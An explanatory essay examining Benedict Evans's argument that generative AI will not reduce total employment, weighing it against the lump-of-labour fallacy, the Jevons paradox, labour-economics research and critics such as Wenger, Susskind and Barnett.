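# Benedict Evans's essay "AI and the automation of work" and the lump-of-labour fallacy

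## What Evans argued in 2023

The technology analyst Benedict Evans published the essay *AI and the automation of work* on his website on 2 July 2023. He argued that generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, is one more wave of automation in a series that began about two hundred years ago. By default, he argued, it will destroy some jobs and create others without reducing the total, as the earlier waves did. Workers have worried about losing their jobs to automation since the series began. English textile workers smashed machinery in the 1810s, and by 2023 people who write, code and answer queries for a living were worried too.

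Evans began as an equity analyst in investment banking and then worked in strategy and business development at Orange, Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to the Computer History Museum's profile *Benedict Evans*. He joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2014, left in 2020 and has since worked as an independent analyst, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026). He is not a labour economist, and this shows in the essay, which covers how companies buy software in detail but does not discuss wages.

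Evans wrote the essay in response to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released in November 2022. He wrote that it had "apparently" passed 100 million users in about six months. Data from Productiv, a firm that tracks companies' software, suggested that it was already among the dozen most common "shadow IT" apps, the programs that staff use without their employer's approval. Evans asked how many jobs this would take, how fast, and whether new jobs could replace them. He didn't estimate the number of jobs, and the essay is about the other two questions.

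A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from text to produce likely continuations. Automation means getting a machine to do a task that a person used to do. Net employment is the number of people in work after counting both jobs lost and jobs created. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions, but in Evans's essay it means a system that could do anything people can do, without the errors of today's systems.

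Evans speaks only of net employment, and in a growing population the total number of jobs can rise while the share of adults in work falls. He seems to be arguing for the stronger claim that people who want work will go on finding it, but his statement about the past would be true even if that claim were false.

### The five premises

Evans does not number his steps. The argument comes apart fairly naturally into five premises (P1 to P5) and a conclusion.

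Evans argues that two centuries of automation have removed whole classes of jobs, but that "over time the total number of jobs doesn't go down". The new jobs were always hard to predict. He writes that nobody in 1800 would have predicted that a million Americans would be working on railways in 1900, and nobody in 1900 would have predicted software engineers.

Evans's second premise (P2) is that this pattern has a cause. If a machine makes shoes more cheaply, more people can buy shoes, and they have money left over for other things, which somebody has to make. Evans is arguing against the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so people must lose whatever work machines take on. He needs P2 because he wants to show "why that is inherent in the process", which a track record alone can't do.

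Evans argues that firms buy more office work when it gets cheaper. This is the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper to use and so can raise total use of it. He applies the paradox to typewriters, adding machines, mainframes and spreadsheets, and writes of the early office machines' effect on clerks that "Automation plus the Jevons Paradox meant more jobs." He uses it to address the remaining worry that, after taking over the work of legs, then arms, then fingers, machines may now take over the work of brains and leave people with no higher-level work to move into.

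Evans argued that because LLMs make errors, they increase what a worker can do rather than replace the worker. An LLM matches patterns, so a lawyer who asks it for precedents may get things that merely look like precedents. He compared this to having "infinite interns that can write anything for you, but you have to check".

Evans argued that whatever generative AI does to the workplace "will take years, not weeks", because large firms buy finished products rather than raw technology and have good reasons not to change their systems suddenly.

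Evans concludes that "by default, we should expect LLMs to destroy, displace, create ...", as earlier office technology did. At the end of the essay he adds that there seems to be no reason, before the evidence comes in, to think this wave will be "more or less painful than all the others".

P4 combines two separate passages from the essay. Evans first writes that "you need the person" at the end of his history of office machines, where he reasons by extension that spreadsheets needed accountants, so LLMs will need somebody too. He gives a reason specific to LLMs only later, in the passage on errors. A typewriter needed a typist because it could not compose a letter. An LLM can, so P4 depends mostly on the later passage.

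### What the conclusion commits him to

The conclusion makes two claims, one about the number of jobs and one about how painful the change will be, and they rest on different premises. The history in P1, the mechanism in P2 and the office record in P3 all bear on the number of jobs. P5, on the slowness of companies, bears almost entirely on the pain of the transition. Evans makes this fairly clear in his reply to the objection that LLMs are spreading much faster than PCs or the internet did. The objector he imagines grants that net employment may hold in the long run, and says only that people will have less time to adjust. Evans replies with P5. So if companies adopted AI quickly, his forecast about total employment could still hold, but his reassurance about the transition would be in doubt.

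Evans needs P4 to apply P1 to P3 to LLMs. Past machines are evidence about LLMs only if LLMs belong to the same class, and Evans puts them there mainly because of their errors. If a system no longer needed a person to check its work, P1 to P3 would still be true of typewriters and spreadsheets, but they would be a less useful guide to that system.

Evans also considers the objection that an LLM is more general than earlier software. A large company runs hundreds of specialised programs, and if one prompt box could absorb many of them, automation would go faster and further. He replies that a law partner who wants a first draft and an insurance salesperson who is challenging a claim need different tooling and have to steer the machine in completely different ways. Spreadsheets and databases are general-purpose too, and companies still built many separate products on top of them. He thinks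 it just as likely that LLMs will set off a new round of specialised products, as startups find problems nobody had recognised. This is a reasonable reading of how the software industry has behaved, but we can infer little from it about how many people a firm will need once it has bought those products.

Evans uses "by default" for an assumption that should hold until somebody gives a good reason to abandon it. He does not forecast employment for 2030 or any other year, but he argues that the reasons offered in mid-2023 were not good enough. Critics can either supply a better reason or deny that the historical record should be the default.

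His closing sentence is weaker than it may sound. He says only that he has no reason to expect more pain than before, and he sees no reason to expect less either. The comparison with "all the others" is also not a gentle one, because it includes the mechanisation of weaving as well as the PC, which most office workers lived through without losing their livelihood.

Evans attaches four qualifications. The first three come near the start, before he has given any economics, and readers who know only the conclusion tend to miss them:

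- The transition hurts. Each wave brings "frictional pain and dislocation", in his phrase.
- The new jobs sometimes go to different people in different places.
- History alone does not prove the point. He calls it "insufficient to take it on faith" that new jobs will come because they always have, which is why he goes on to P2.
- AGI would be different. With a system that made no errors and could do anything people do, a firm might not have one accountant doing the work of ten; it might just have the machine. Evans's answer is that no such system existed and that computer scientists could not agree on whether one was close.

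The first two of these separate the claim that net employment will hold from the claim that nobody will be harmed. Suppose an insurer closes a call centre in Sunderland and dismisses a thousand people. Over the next five years, its customers spend what they save on premiums, and that spending supports a thousand new physiotherapists, gardeners and game designers, most of them in London and most of them under thirty. Net employment has held, but a claims handler of fifty-five may never earn the old salary again. Evans makes only the first claim, and his own qualifications contradict the second. He does add that over time "we have all become more prosperous", but he is describing generations rather than individual workers. The essay doesn't discuss how long the painful period lasts, what the new jobs pay, or what governments should do for the people affected in the meantime.

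### The case as Evans put it in 2026

Evans has kept to this position. His fullest recent statement of it is *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, an interview with Lenny Rachitsky on Lenny's Podcast (31 May 2026). According to the episode description, his most controversial opinion is that AI is "only as big" as the internet or mobile. He compared the present to 1997, when the internet was plainly important but almost nobody could tell what people would build on it. On jobs, he repeated the 2023 sequence, starting with the losses: people lose their work, some towns hollow out, and society ends up richer. He thinks things will probably be okay.

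Evans makes the same point with a different comparison in Farnam Street's *Why AI Isn't What You Think*, where he calls himself a centrist. He considers AI only the biggest thing since the iPhone, whereas others compare it to electricity or the industrial revolution. His base case is another "platform shift", the industry's term for a change in the technology everybody builds on, such as the move from PCs to smartphones. He expects the effect on employment to be "kind of like the impact on employment from the other platform shifts".

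The comparison "only as big" adds little to Evans's 2023 argument about the total number of jobs. P1 already covers two hundred years, including railways and factories, so someone who thinks AI is as big as the industrial revolution can still accept his claim about net employment. The comparison does matter for how painful the adjustment might be. If AI is about the size of the internet, the adjustment might resemble that of the 1990s and 2000s; if AI is the size of industrialisation, the adjustment might be much harsher. The size is Evans's judgement, and the record of earlier waves cannot settle it.

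In 2026 Evans added a question for individual workers. On Lenny's Podcast he rejected asking what percentage of a job AI can do and proposed asking "Is this a task or a job?" A task is one piece of work, and a job is the bundle of tasks and judgement for which someone gets paid. He had given the same advice in March to an audience of designers, marketers and startup founders, telling them to work out what their customers are really buying, according to Semafor's *Workers need to figure out their 'real' job in AI age* (2026). The question partly fills the gap that the 2023 essay left between total employment and the individual worker. *AI eats the world* (2026), his May slide deck, applies it to outsourced office work in the Philippines, which he puts at two million jobs and 8% of the country's GDP, and leaves the answer open. If those jobs turn out to be tasks, his claim about net employment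 could still hold for the world as a whole, even though the Philippines would have lost an industry.

Evans has hardly changed his view of the pace of change. In *AI, tools and transformation* (September 2026), he still describes an 18-month sales process between a good idea and a company that uses it. He is also no more confident about where the technology is heading. According to traeai's summary *Where AI Is Headed*, he told Rachitsky that there is no theory of intelligence and no theory of how far the models can improve, which is close to what he wrote about AGI in 2023. On one slide in the May deck, he reduces all questions about AI to two possible answers, either that no one knows or that we should look at what happened the last time everything changed. On another, he tells the audience to "presume radical uncertainty". The two slides are compatible, because precedent is a default for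 when one does not know, although people should rely on it less as the uncertainty grows.

One slide in that deck also gives some reason to doubt P4. Evans's list of what AI can now automate includes anything "where verification is scalable", meaning that the output is easy enough to check in bulk. In 2023, his reason for keeping a person involved was that someone had to check the output. Code is the obvious case where software can do part of the checking, by running tests, and Evans names coding among the uses that are working first. He still has a slide on "infinite interns", but he now asks what a company could do with a million of them listening to every customer call, which is more than any manager could check by hand.

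## The lump-of-labour fallacy and who does the new work

Evans wrote that any first-year economics student would answer the worry about machines and jobs partly by citing the lump-of-labour fallacy. The term comes from David Schloss, a British economist who studied how firms paid their workers. He first described "the theory of the Lump of Labour" as a fallacy in 1891, in an article on why working men disliked piece-work (pay by the item instead of by the hour). Some sources give the date as 1892, probably because Schloss reprinted the article in his book *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*, which The Spectator reviewed on 18 June 1892. In *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, Tom Walker traces the phrase to the 1891 article and adds that Schloss had used it once before, as working-class slang.

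Schloss illustrated the belief with a man who made washers on a boring machine in a dockyard. The man told a visitor that he made about twice as many a day now that he was on piece-work, and said he knew this was wrong because "I am taking away the work of another man." He was troubled by working faster for piece rates, though people now tell the story as one about a machine. Schloss himself made the comparison with machinery, writing that nobody thinks we could find work for the unemployed by giving up steam ploughs for wooden ones and finally scratching the ground with our fingers. So Evans's use of the term against fears of automation is close to what Schloss meant.

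Economists have more often cited the fallacy against shorter working hours, and Walker objects to that. Schloss had expressly set aside the length of the working day, and he favoured an eight-hour day. Later writers used his phrase to argue against shorter hours and accused reformers of assuming a fixed amount of work, which the reformers had repeatedly denied. In 2018, under the pen name Sandwichman, Walker offered $100 for each verified statement of the belief by a Luddite, one of the machine-breakers of the 1810s. Some workers did reason in roughly this way. A trade union magazine that Schloss quoted complained that a man who earns two weeks' wages in one week of piece-work "robs his fellow of a week's employment", which is true only if the amount of work is fixed.

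Still, Walker is right that a person can want shorter hours without believing that the amount of work is fixed. Walker (2007), in *Why economists dislike a lump of labor*, revives a 1909 theory by the economist Sydney Chapman, who argued that rested workers often produce as much in a shorter day as tired ones do in a longer day. Walker thinks the resulting lower costs could support more jobs. Likewise, some people who fear losing their jobs to AI do assume that there is only so much work to do, but others have a different reason, and pointing out the fallacy does not answer them.

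### From cheaper shoes to new jobs

Some numbers help to separate the steps in Evans's shoe example. Suppose a town buys 1,000 pairs of shoes a year at £50, for £50,000. A machine brings the price down to £30, and the town now buys 1,200 pairs for £36,000. Its people have more shoes and £14,000 left to spend on other things. They discover new wants, and somebody gets a job supplying what they want.

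The early steps of the argument are fairly safe. The shoe company might keep the saving as profit instead of cutting its price, but then its owners have the money and will probably spend or invest it. The last step is weaker, because Evans explains why there will be new demand but assumes that people will do the work of meeting it. Most of the town's £14,000 would become somebody's wages if it were spent on haircuts, but hardly any would if it were spent on films that software generates on request.

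A little arithmetic makes the gap exact. The number of people in work equals

N = sY / w

where Y is the value of everything the economy produces, s is the share of that value that goes to workers, and w is average pay. Somebody who commits the lump-of-labour fallacy treats Y as fixed, and Evans is right that it isn't. But suppose Y doubles while s falls from 60% to 25%. Total pay then falls by a sixth, and either fewer people have jobs or the average job pays less. No step in the shoe example rules this out.

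Evans writes that his model shows why new jobs are "inherent in the process", which is too strong. But his closing line, "Don't worry about AI!", reads as a joke at the student's expense, since he immediately raises the objection that machines can now do mental work. His answer to that objection, the Jevons paradox, is again mainly about how much work firms will want done.

In *The Magic Employment Fallacy*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger disputes the word "inherent". He borrows the replicator from *Star Trek*, a device that makes anything from scratch without human help. People keep thinking of new things to make, so demand for replicators soars and the economy grows enormously. But other replicators make the replicators, so the growth creates no jobs. Wenger's "Magic Employment Fallacy" is the belief that growth must always create enough new work to replace the work machines took.

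He allows one exception for handmade objects, which a replicator cannot make and which people may value a great deal. He calls jobs like making them "human qua human", a term he takes from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, and he can imagine a good society with many such jobs, though one very unlike ours.

Wenger stipulates that the replicator needs no people, so his example shows only that growth without jobs is possible. That is enough to refute the word "inherent", but it barely weakens Evans's more modest claim that we should expect new jobs by default. The example also refutes a stronger argument that investors were still making in the spring of 2026. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, published by Evans's former firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the fear of mass unemployment "only works if you assume human wants and ideas suddenly freeze". Wenger's example has no jobs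 even though people's wants never freeze.

The economist Daniel Susskind, Gresham Professor of Business, gives a more gradual version of the objection. In his April lecture *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) describes two forces. Machines substitute for people when they take over a task, and they complement people when they raise the demand for tasks that people still do. Past generations worried too much because they saw the substitution and underestimated the complementary effect. So far Susskind agrees with Evans.

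But Susskind thinks the complementing force could weaken as machines improve. In an earlier talk he called the mistake of ignoring this the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". Technology does increase the amount of work to be done, he said, but people won't necessarily be the best at doing the extra work. If machines are also better at the new tasks, rising demand creates more work for machines. Wenger's argument relies on a magic device, whereas Susskind's requires only that machines take on new tasks a little faster than people can move into them. He expects any such change to come as "a withering" of demand for human work, which he considers possible but not inevitable.

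Susskind also separates two kinds of unemployment that Evans's essay doesn't clearly distinguish. Unemployment is frictional when there are enough jobs but people lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place or can't see themselves doing that sort of work, and structural when there are too few jobs. Evans concedes the first when he writes of "frictional pain". P2 is his argument against the second, and it has a gap at the point Susskind identifies.

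Economists who write about technological unemployment are less confident than Evans's first-year student. For *What is Technological Unemployment?*, Küsters and Schneider (2025) read all 153 articles that mention the term in twelve leading economics journals, going back to the journals' first issues. They found "a surprising consensus" that technological change may cause unemployment. They also checked 43 recent textbooks and the 19 editions of Paul Samuelson's, and found that textbooks leave the subject out. The consensus is looser than it sounds because most of the articles define the term briefly and vaguely, so "may cause unemployment" can mean a bad year for one trade, which Evans would accept. Economists who think the idea is empty are also less likely to write about it. Even so, the student has probably learned a simpler answer than the research supports.

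### What the record of new work shows

If logic can't guarantee new jobs for people, the argument depends more on the historical record. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how much new work the United States has created since 1940. They used the Census Bureau's index of the job titles that people write on their forms, which has about 35,000 titles in each edition. When staff repeatedly find a title that fits no existing entry, their managers decide whether to add it. The economists compared successive editions and discarded titles that only reworded old ones. The index gained "Airplane designer" in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010.

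They estimate that roughly 60% of Americans at work in 2018 had jobs under titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. The economists assumed that if 40% of the titles in an occupation were new, 40% of its workers held them. When they checked this method against full records from the 1940 census, occupations with more new titles did have more workers holding those titles, though less than in proportion. A new title also doesn't always mean a new activity. Restaurants had sommeliers before 2010, for example, but too few for the index to list. With those allowances, the study supports P1 well, because the amount of new work has been very large and a forecaster in 1940 could hardly have listed it.

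It gives less support to P2, because Autor and colleagues also asked where the new work came from. They matched US patents from 1920 to 2018 with occupations, using software that measures how close texts are in meaning. A patent counted as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces and as automation if it resembled the tasks the occupation's workers perform, so one patent could count as both. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for the occupation that includes nail technicians, and a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counted as automation for mail handlers.

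New job titles appeared where augmentation was strong, but automation did not predict them. To test causation, the economists looked only at the part of each flow of patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. They found that augmentation created new work and raised employment in an occupation, while automation lowered employment and created no new work.

Evans's shoe machine is automation in this sense, but the finding damages his argument less than it might seem to, because the study compares occupations with one another. Evans said that the savings would spread through the economy, not that shoemakers would get the new jobs. If shoe buyers spend their savings on manicures, comparing shoemakers with nail technicians won't show that the shoe machine led to the extra manicures. Another of the study's results fits his account. New job titles appeared faster in occupations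 where changes in the age of the population had raised demand, and more slowly where Chinese imports had cut it. The study does undermine the idea that automation itself creates the jobs that replace those it removes. Much of the new work depended on other inventions that made people's output more valuable, and a wave of technology could contain few of those.

The kind of new work has also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in factories and offices, at middling pay. Since 1980, most has been in well-paid professions, with badly paid services second. New jobs for workers without a college education have mostly been in those services. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has cut demand for workers more sharply since 1980, while augmentation has not raised it more than before. They warn that their measures are too coarse to settle this.

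Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, reach a similar result by another route. They use "displacement" for automation that takes tasks from workers, and "reinstatement" for the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. Such new tasks always raise labour's share of income, the s in the formula above. They inferred the size of both effects from data on US industries, and attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Employment still grew, so P1 holds, but reinstatement was already offsetting less of the displacement before chatbots were on sale.

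Aggregate employment figures don't show what happened to individual workers. The a16z article uses the example of travel agents, taken from Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, and the weekly earnings of the agents who remain have risen from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%. The share of all Americans in work, adjusted for an ageing population, is about what it was in 2000. This share is a better measure for Evans's argument than the number of jobs. The article concludes that the departed agents found work elsewhere. Some surely did, but the national average would be just as steady if a travel agent retired early and a graduate got a job in software.

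### If a machine could do anything

All this evidence comes from machines that left people plenty of work to do. Evans accepts that AGI would be different, because then "you don't need the person". He has two replies to people who raise this possibility.

One of Evans's replies is that the objection can become circular. He parodies it as asking whether a machine that could do anything people do, without today's limitations, could do anything people can do, without those limitations. That question is empty, but the worried person is making a different claim, that if such a machine existed, firms would stop hiring people. This claim assumes a lot, but it isn't circular, because it draws a conclusion about what employers would pay for from a premise about what a machine can do. Similarly, "If the river rises ten metres, the town will flood" assumes a great deal of rain, and residents should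 still want to know how likely that is. Some economists deny that AGI would end human work, which they couldn't do if the claim were true by definition.

His other reply, that AGI does not exist and nobody knows whether it is close, is better because the dispute should be about how likely and how near AGI is. But if nobody can say whether such a system is five years away or fifty, its absence in 2023 is a reason to expect ordinary automation in 2024 and a much weaker reason to expect it in 2040. Susskind notes that the heads of the large technology companies now say they will build AI that outperforms people at every economically useful task within five to ten years. They have an interest in saying so, but it is still worth estimating how likely they are to be right.

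Evans also overlooks the cases between AGI and ordinary automation when he writes that without AGI "we have only another wave of automation". Susskind's withering could begin well before any machine can do everything. It would be enough for machines to take most of the new tasks that growth creates, even if people kept many of the old ones.

### Horses and comparative advantage

In *What About The Horses?* (2025), the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people would still have valuable work alongside AGI. His case starts with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. He imagines an AI that can replace either 1,000 software engineers or two economists. Moving the AI from economics to programming gains the work of 1,000 engineers and loses that of only two economists, so it makes sense to hire two human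 economists and let the AI write code.

Readers of an earlier post had asked Tabarrok why the number of horses collapsed after engines arrived, since horses too must have had a comparative advantage in something. Tabarrok answers that engines were about a hundred times better than horses at everything horses did, so there was little to gain from dividing the work between them. He calls two kinds of labour perfect substitutes when one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. Horses and engines were close to perfect substitutes, but people and computers aren't, because computers multiply ten-digit numbers easily and have trouble moving around a room. Even workers with and without a degree are far from perfect substitutes.

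He gives two more differences between people and horses. People use new technology to become more productive, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. People also own the machines, so they will spend the gains, partly on things that other people make. When engines made food and transport cheap, people spent the extra income on goods that horses couldn't supply.

Tabarrok reports that two of his critics, the researcher Matthew Barnett and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, basically accept that AGI would not make human labour worthless. They reply that it could still make labour worth less than it costs to keep a person alive. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that they can live on the pay. Suppose an hour of AI time costs £10 and does the work of two economists. No employer will then pay a human economist more than £5 an hour for the same work. If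 the AI's price falls to 10p, the limit is 5p. The economist in Tabarrok's example gains a lot from the trade only while AI time is scarce.

Barnett's model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. It uses a standard production function, in which output depends on technology A, capital K and labour L:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Competitive firms pay each worker what one more worker would add, so the wage is

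w = (1−α) A (K/L)^α

With the usual textbook value of one third for α, a tenfold rise in labour, nearly all of it AI, cuts the wage by more than half if capital and technology stay the same. The high return on capital then attracts investment, and if capital also grows tenfold, the wage recovers. The recovery may take a long time if firms can copy AI workers faster than they can build factories, and it may never be complete if the best sites for factories are already in use. Barnett grants that AGI could speed up innovation, and so raise A, by enough to outweigh the fall in the wage.

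Tabarrok rejects the assumption of perfect substitution, which does not hold for today's machines. He admits that wages could fall even without perfect substitution, because AI might make the things people produce so abundant that their price drops faster than productivity rises, which is roughly what happened to the horse. He therefore relies mostly on technology, investment and new demand, which have raised wages in the past even as the supply of workers grew enormously. He says he would be proved wrong, and workers would suffer, if robotics advanced quickly while machine intelligence stalled, because robots would then match people task for task without making the economy much richer. The same would be true if people came to spend most of their income on status goods in virtual worlds that only AI could make.

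The weakest part of his defence is the prediction that people will keep moving up to higher-level work, so that once AI does the work of graduate students, everybody can run a research lab. Susskind's objection applies here, because an AI that can do the students' work may soon be able to run the lab. Ownership of the machines also does little for people who own none and live on wages.

The exchange also shows a problem with Evans's measure of success. Barnett and Mowshowitz describe an economy in which people could still find work, so the number of jobs might hold up for some time. In the formula, N holds steady because w has collapsed. Evans would be right about total employment, but the prosperity that came with it in the past would be gone.

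## The Jevons paradox and the history of office work

Evans uses P3 to answer what he considers the most fundamental challenge to his view, that automation has moved up from legs to brains and will leave people no other kind of work to move into. He replies that machines have been doing office work for 150 years. Copying a letter and adding up a column of figures are both mental work, and firms that bought machines for these tasks went on to hire more clerks. The correction is fair because "brains" covers many kinds of work, some of which machines took over long ago. How reassuring it is depends on why firms hired the clerks. Evans explains the hiring by the Jevons paradox, which raises employment only under a condition he doesn't spell out.

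### From coal to clerks

In 1865 British industry ran on coal, and some people hoped that more efficient engines and furnaces would make the supply last longer. The economist William Stanley Jevons, in *The Coal Question*, called this "wholly a confusion of ideas". When a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and people buy more of it. Eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Scottish ironmasters had cut the coal used per ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, yet their total use of coal had risen tenfold, which implies that they were making more than thirty times as much iron.

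Evans applies the paradox to labour, where Jevons first saw the pattern. Before discussing coal, Jevons observes that new machinery throws people out of work "for the moment", but that demand for the cheaper products eventually creates more employment than before. His example is the seamstress, whose wages often rose after the sewing machine arrived.

In the same chapter, Jevons also expected better engines to increase the use of coal and to replace still more hand labour. If LLMs become cheaper and more capable, the paradox most directly predicts that firms will use more LLMs. For it to predict that they will also employ more people, office workers must be like the coal and LLMs like the better engine, getting more out of each hour of work. That assumption is P4. Wenger adds, on his blog Continuations, that Jevons was eventually wrong about the demand for coal because he had not allowed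 for oil and natural gas. Firms may likewise find a substitute for office workers.

The Jevons paradox concerns demand for a single product, whereas the lump-of-labour point concerns the whole economy. If accounts become cheaper, firms may want more accounts, while money saved on shoes can create jobs in any trade. Farming shows that the paradox can fail while total employment grows. People can eat only so much, and agriculture's share of the American workforce fell from 40% in 1900 to under 2% today, according to *The task is not the job*, a post on the economist Luis Garicano's blog, Silicon Continent. If P3 fails for programmers or accountants, P2 could still support Evans's claim about net employment, but many of those people would need a different occupation.

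### How much demand has to grow

The number of jobs in a trade depends on two things:

labour = output × labour per unit

Automation reduces the labour needed for each unit, so output has to grow enough to make up for it. Wenger takes the example of a 90% saving in labour. Each unit then needs a tenth of the work, so the trade must sell ten times as much to keep everybody employed. He thinks sales of many products clearly won't grow that much.

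Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Call it e, and suppose it stays constant. Let a be the new amount of labour per unend relative to the old, so that a 90% saving means a = 0.1. If labour is the only cost, pay stays the same and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to a times its old level. Customers then buy a^(−e) times as much, and

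new employment / old employment = a × a^(−e) = a^(1−e)

The effect on jobs depends on whether e is above or below one. If labour is the only cost, the wage bill equals what customers spend, so jobs increase only if customers spend more on the product in total.

Labour is rarely the only cost, though. If it makes up half the cost and the other half (rent, equipment, the AI itself) doesn't change, a 90% saving in labour cuts the price by only 45%, so customers have less reason to buy more. The table shows how many jobs remain after a 90% saving in each case.

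| Price elasticity (e) | Labour is the only cost | Labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 13% |
| 1 | 100% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 316% | 25% |

When workers become ten times as productive and prices fall in line with costs, the effect on employment depends on labour's share of those costs. If labour is the only cost, a price elasticity of demand of 1.5 roughly triples employment. If labour is half the cost, the same elasticity cuts employment by about three quarters, and keeping employment level takes an elasticity of about 3.9. Evans writes only that "Innovation can connect to price elasticity", which is true but doesn't say how elastic demand must be to maintain employment.

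Wenger raises two further objections in his Continuations post. The first is that a monopolist may keep the saving as profit. This weakens the paradox but doesn't eliminate it, since a monopolist whose costs fall can usually earn more by cutting the price somewhat and selling more. The second, which is harder to answer, is that the formula treats customers' incomes as fixed. That is reasonable for one trade, but AI will affect many trades at once, and if wages fall across the economy, people will have less to spend on everything. Wenger grants that demand could still grow if prices fall even faster than incomes. He thinks nobody knows whether they will, so the objection is a reason to be less confident in P3, but not to expect it to fail.

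### Cotton, steel and cars

Demand has sometimes grown faster than productivity. James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied three American industries over periods of a century or more. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Employment in steel and car-making also grew for decades while productivity rose quickly.

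Employment later fell in all three industries. Makers of cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product much more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy one set of clothes. As it gets cheaper, they buy a second set, then curtains, and eventually they have about as much cloth as they want. His rough estimates of the elasticity of demand fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Part of this result comes from his assumption that the values people place on different uses follow a particular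 bell-like distribution, which forces the elasticity below one once the price is low enough. But the rise and fall in jobs is documented, and his model fits it closely.

This makes today's elasticity a poor guide to the effect of a very large price cut. Suppose a consultancy's clients buy 20 reports a month at £80 each, and one more for every £1 cut in the price. Demand at £80 is very elastic (e = 4). Suppose also that labour is the only cost. If the price falls to £50, clients buy 50 reports and the work supports 56% more jobs. If it falls by 90%, to £8, they buy 92 reports, but more than half of the original jobs are gone. An analyst who looked at the first few years would correctly conclude that the Jevons paradox held in that period, but it would not hold for the full price cut.

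Bessen was fairly optimistic about the near future. He expected AI to automate only part of most occupations for ten or twenty years, and he argued that where demand is elastic, faster technical change creates jobs faster. He limited the forecast to that period because markets might later become saturated and AI might completely replace people in many more occupations.

### Clerks, accountants and bookkeepers

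Evans takes his evidence from office work. He writes that by the 1880s a typewriter doubled a clerk's speed and carbon paper added half a dozen copies without extra typing, so one clerk could produce more than ten times as much. Most of that gain depends on somebody wanting the copies, since the gain for a single letter was only twofold. Adding machines then did sums five times faster, yet, Evans writes, "People hired far more clerks."

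American census figures support him, at least from 1910, when the typewriter was already common. About 2 million people did clerical work that year, or 5.2% of everyone employed. By 1980 there were 18.8 million, or 19.3%. These totals include cashiers, whose numbers grew as self-service shops replaced sales staff, so some of the growth happened outside offices. The share then fell to 17.4% in 2000, although the number of clerical workers still rose. The falling share could be the start of the downward half of Bessen's pattern.

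Showing that the machines caused the growth is much harder. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, reviewed three decades of figures and noted that the clerical job losses some people had predicted from the computers of the 1960s did not happen. But they could not test the effect of technology rigorously, because they had no data on clerks' output or how much equipment the clerks used. Without data on output and prices, a rise in the number of clerks has at least two explanations. Paperwork may have become cheaper, so that firms wanted more of it, as Jevons would predict. Or companies and governments may have grown larger and more complicated, and so needed more paperwork whatever its price. A fall is just as ambiguous. Clerical employment dropped between 1981 and 1982, when microprocessors were reaching offices but also during the deepest recession since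 the 1930s.

The same problem applies to accountants. In March 2026, according to Semafor, Evans told a conference that their number rose by 60% in the decade after spreadsheet software appeared. But accountants had been a growing share of the American workforce since 1910, long before Dan Bricklin invented the software spreadsheet in 1979. Tax law, disclosure rules and more elaborate management all gave them work. The 60% rise is evidence against predictions that spreadsheets would make the profession collapse, but it doesn't show that cheaper calculation caused the growth. Evans seems to accept this, since his May 2026 slide about graduates hired by accounting firms notes that there are many stories in the chart and "software is only one of them".

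The number of accountants also depends on the supply of workers. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* reports that the United States had 340,000 fewer accountants than five years earlier, while employers complained that they could not find enough. Taking that fall as proof of automation would be the same mistake in reverse.

Evans also leaves out bookkeepers, who used to do much of the arithmetic and whose share of employment began to fall after 1970. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* counts about 1.5 million clerks in 2025 and projects a loss of 85,600 jobs, or 6%, by 2035. The bureau projects 5% growth for accountants and auditors between 2024 and 2034. Judging the effect of spreadsheets by the number of accountants therefore misses the job losses among bookkeepers.

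Wages and employment can also move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two occupations that both consisted largely of routine work when computers arrived. Over about four decades, employment of accounting clerks fell 32% while their wages rose 39%, and employment of inventory clerks rose 175% while their wages fell 13%.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software removed filing and basic arithmetic, leaving the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. Scanners and inventory systems removed the tracking and pricing that had once needed training, leaving mostly counting and stocking, so many more people could do the job. They found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised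 the vocabulary was in each task's description, which is indirect but doesn't require anyone to decide which jobs are skilled.

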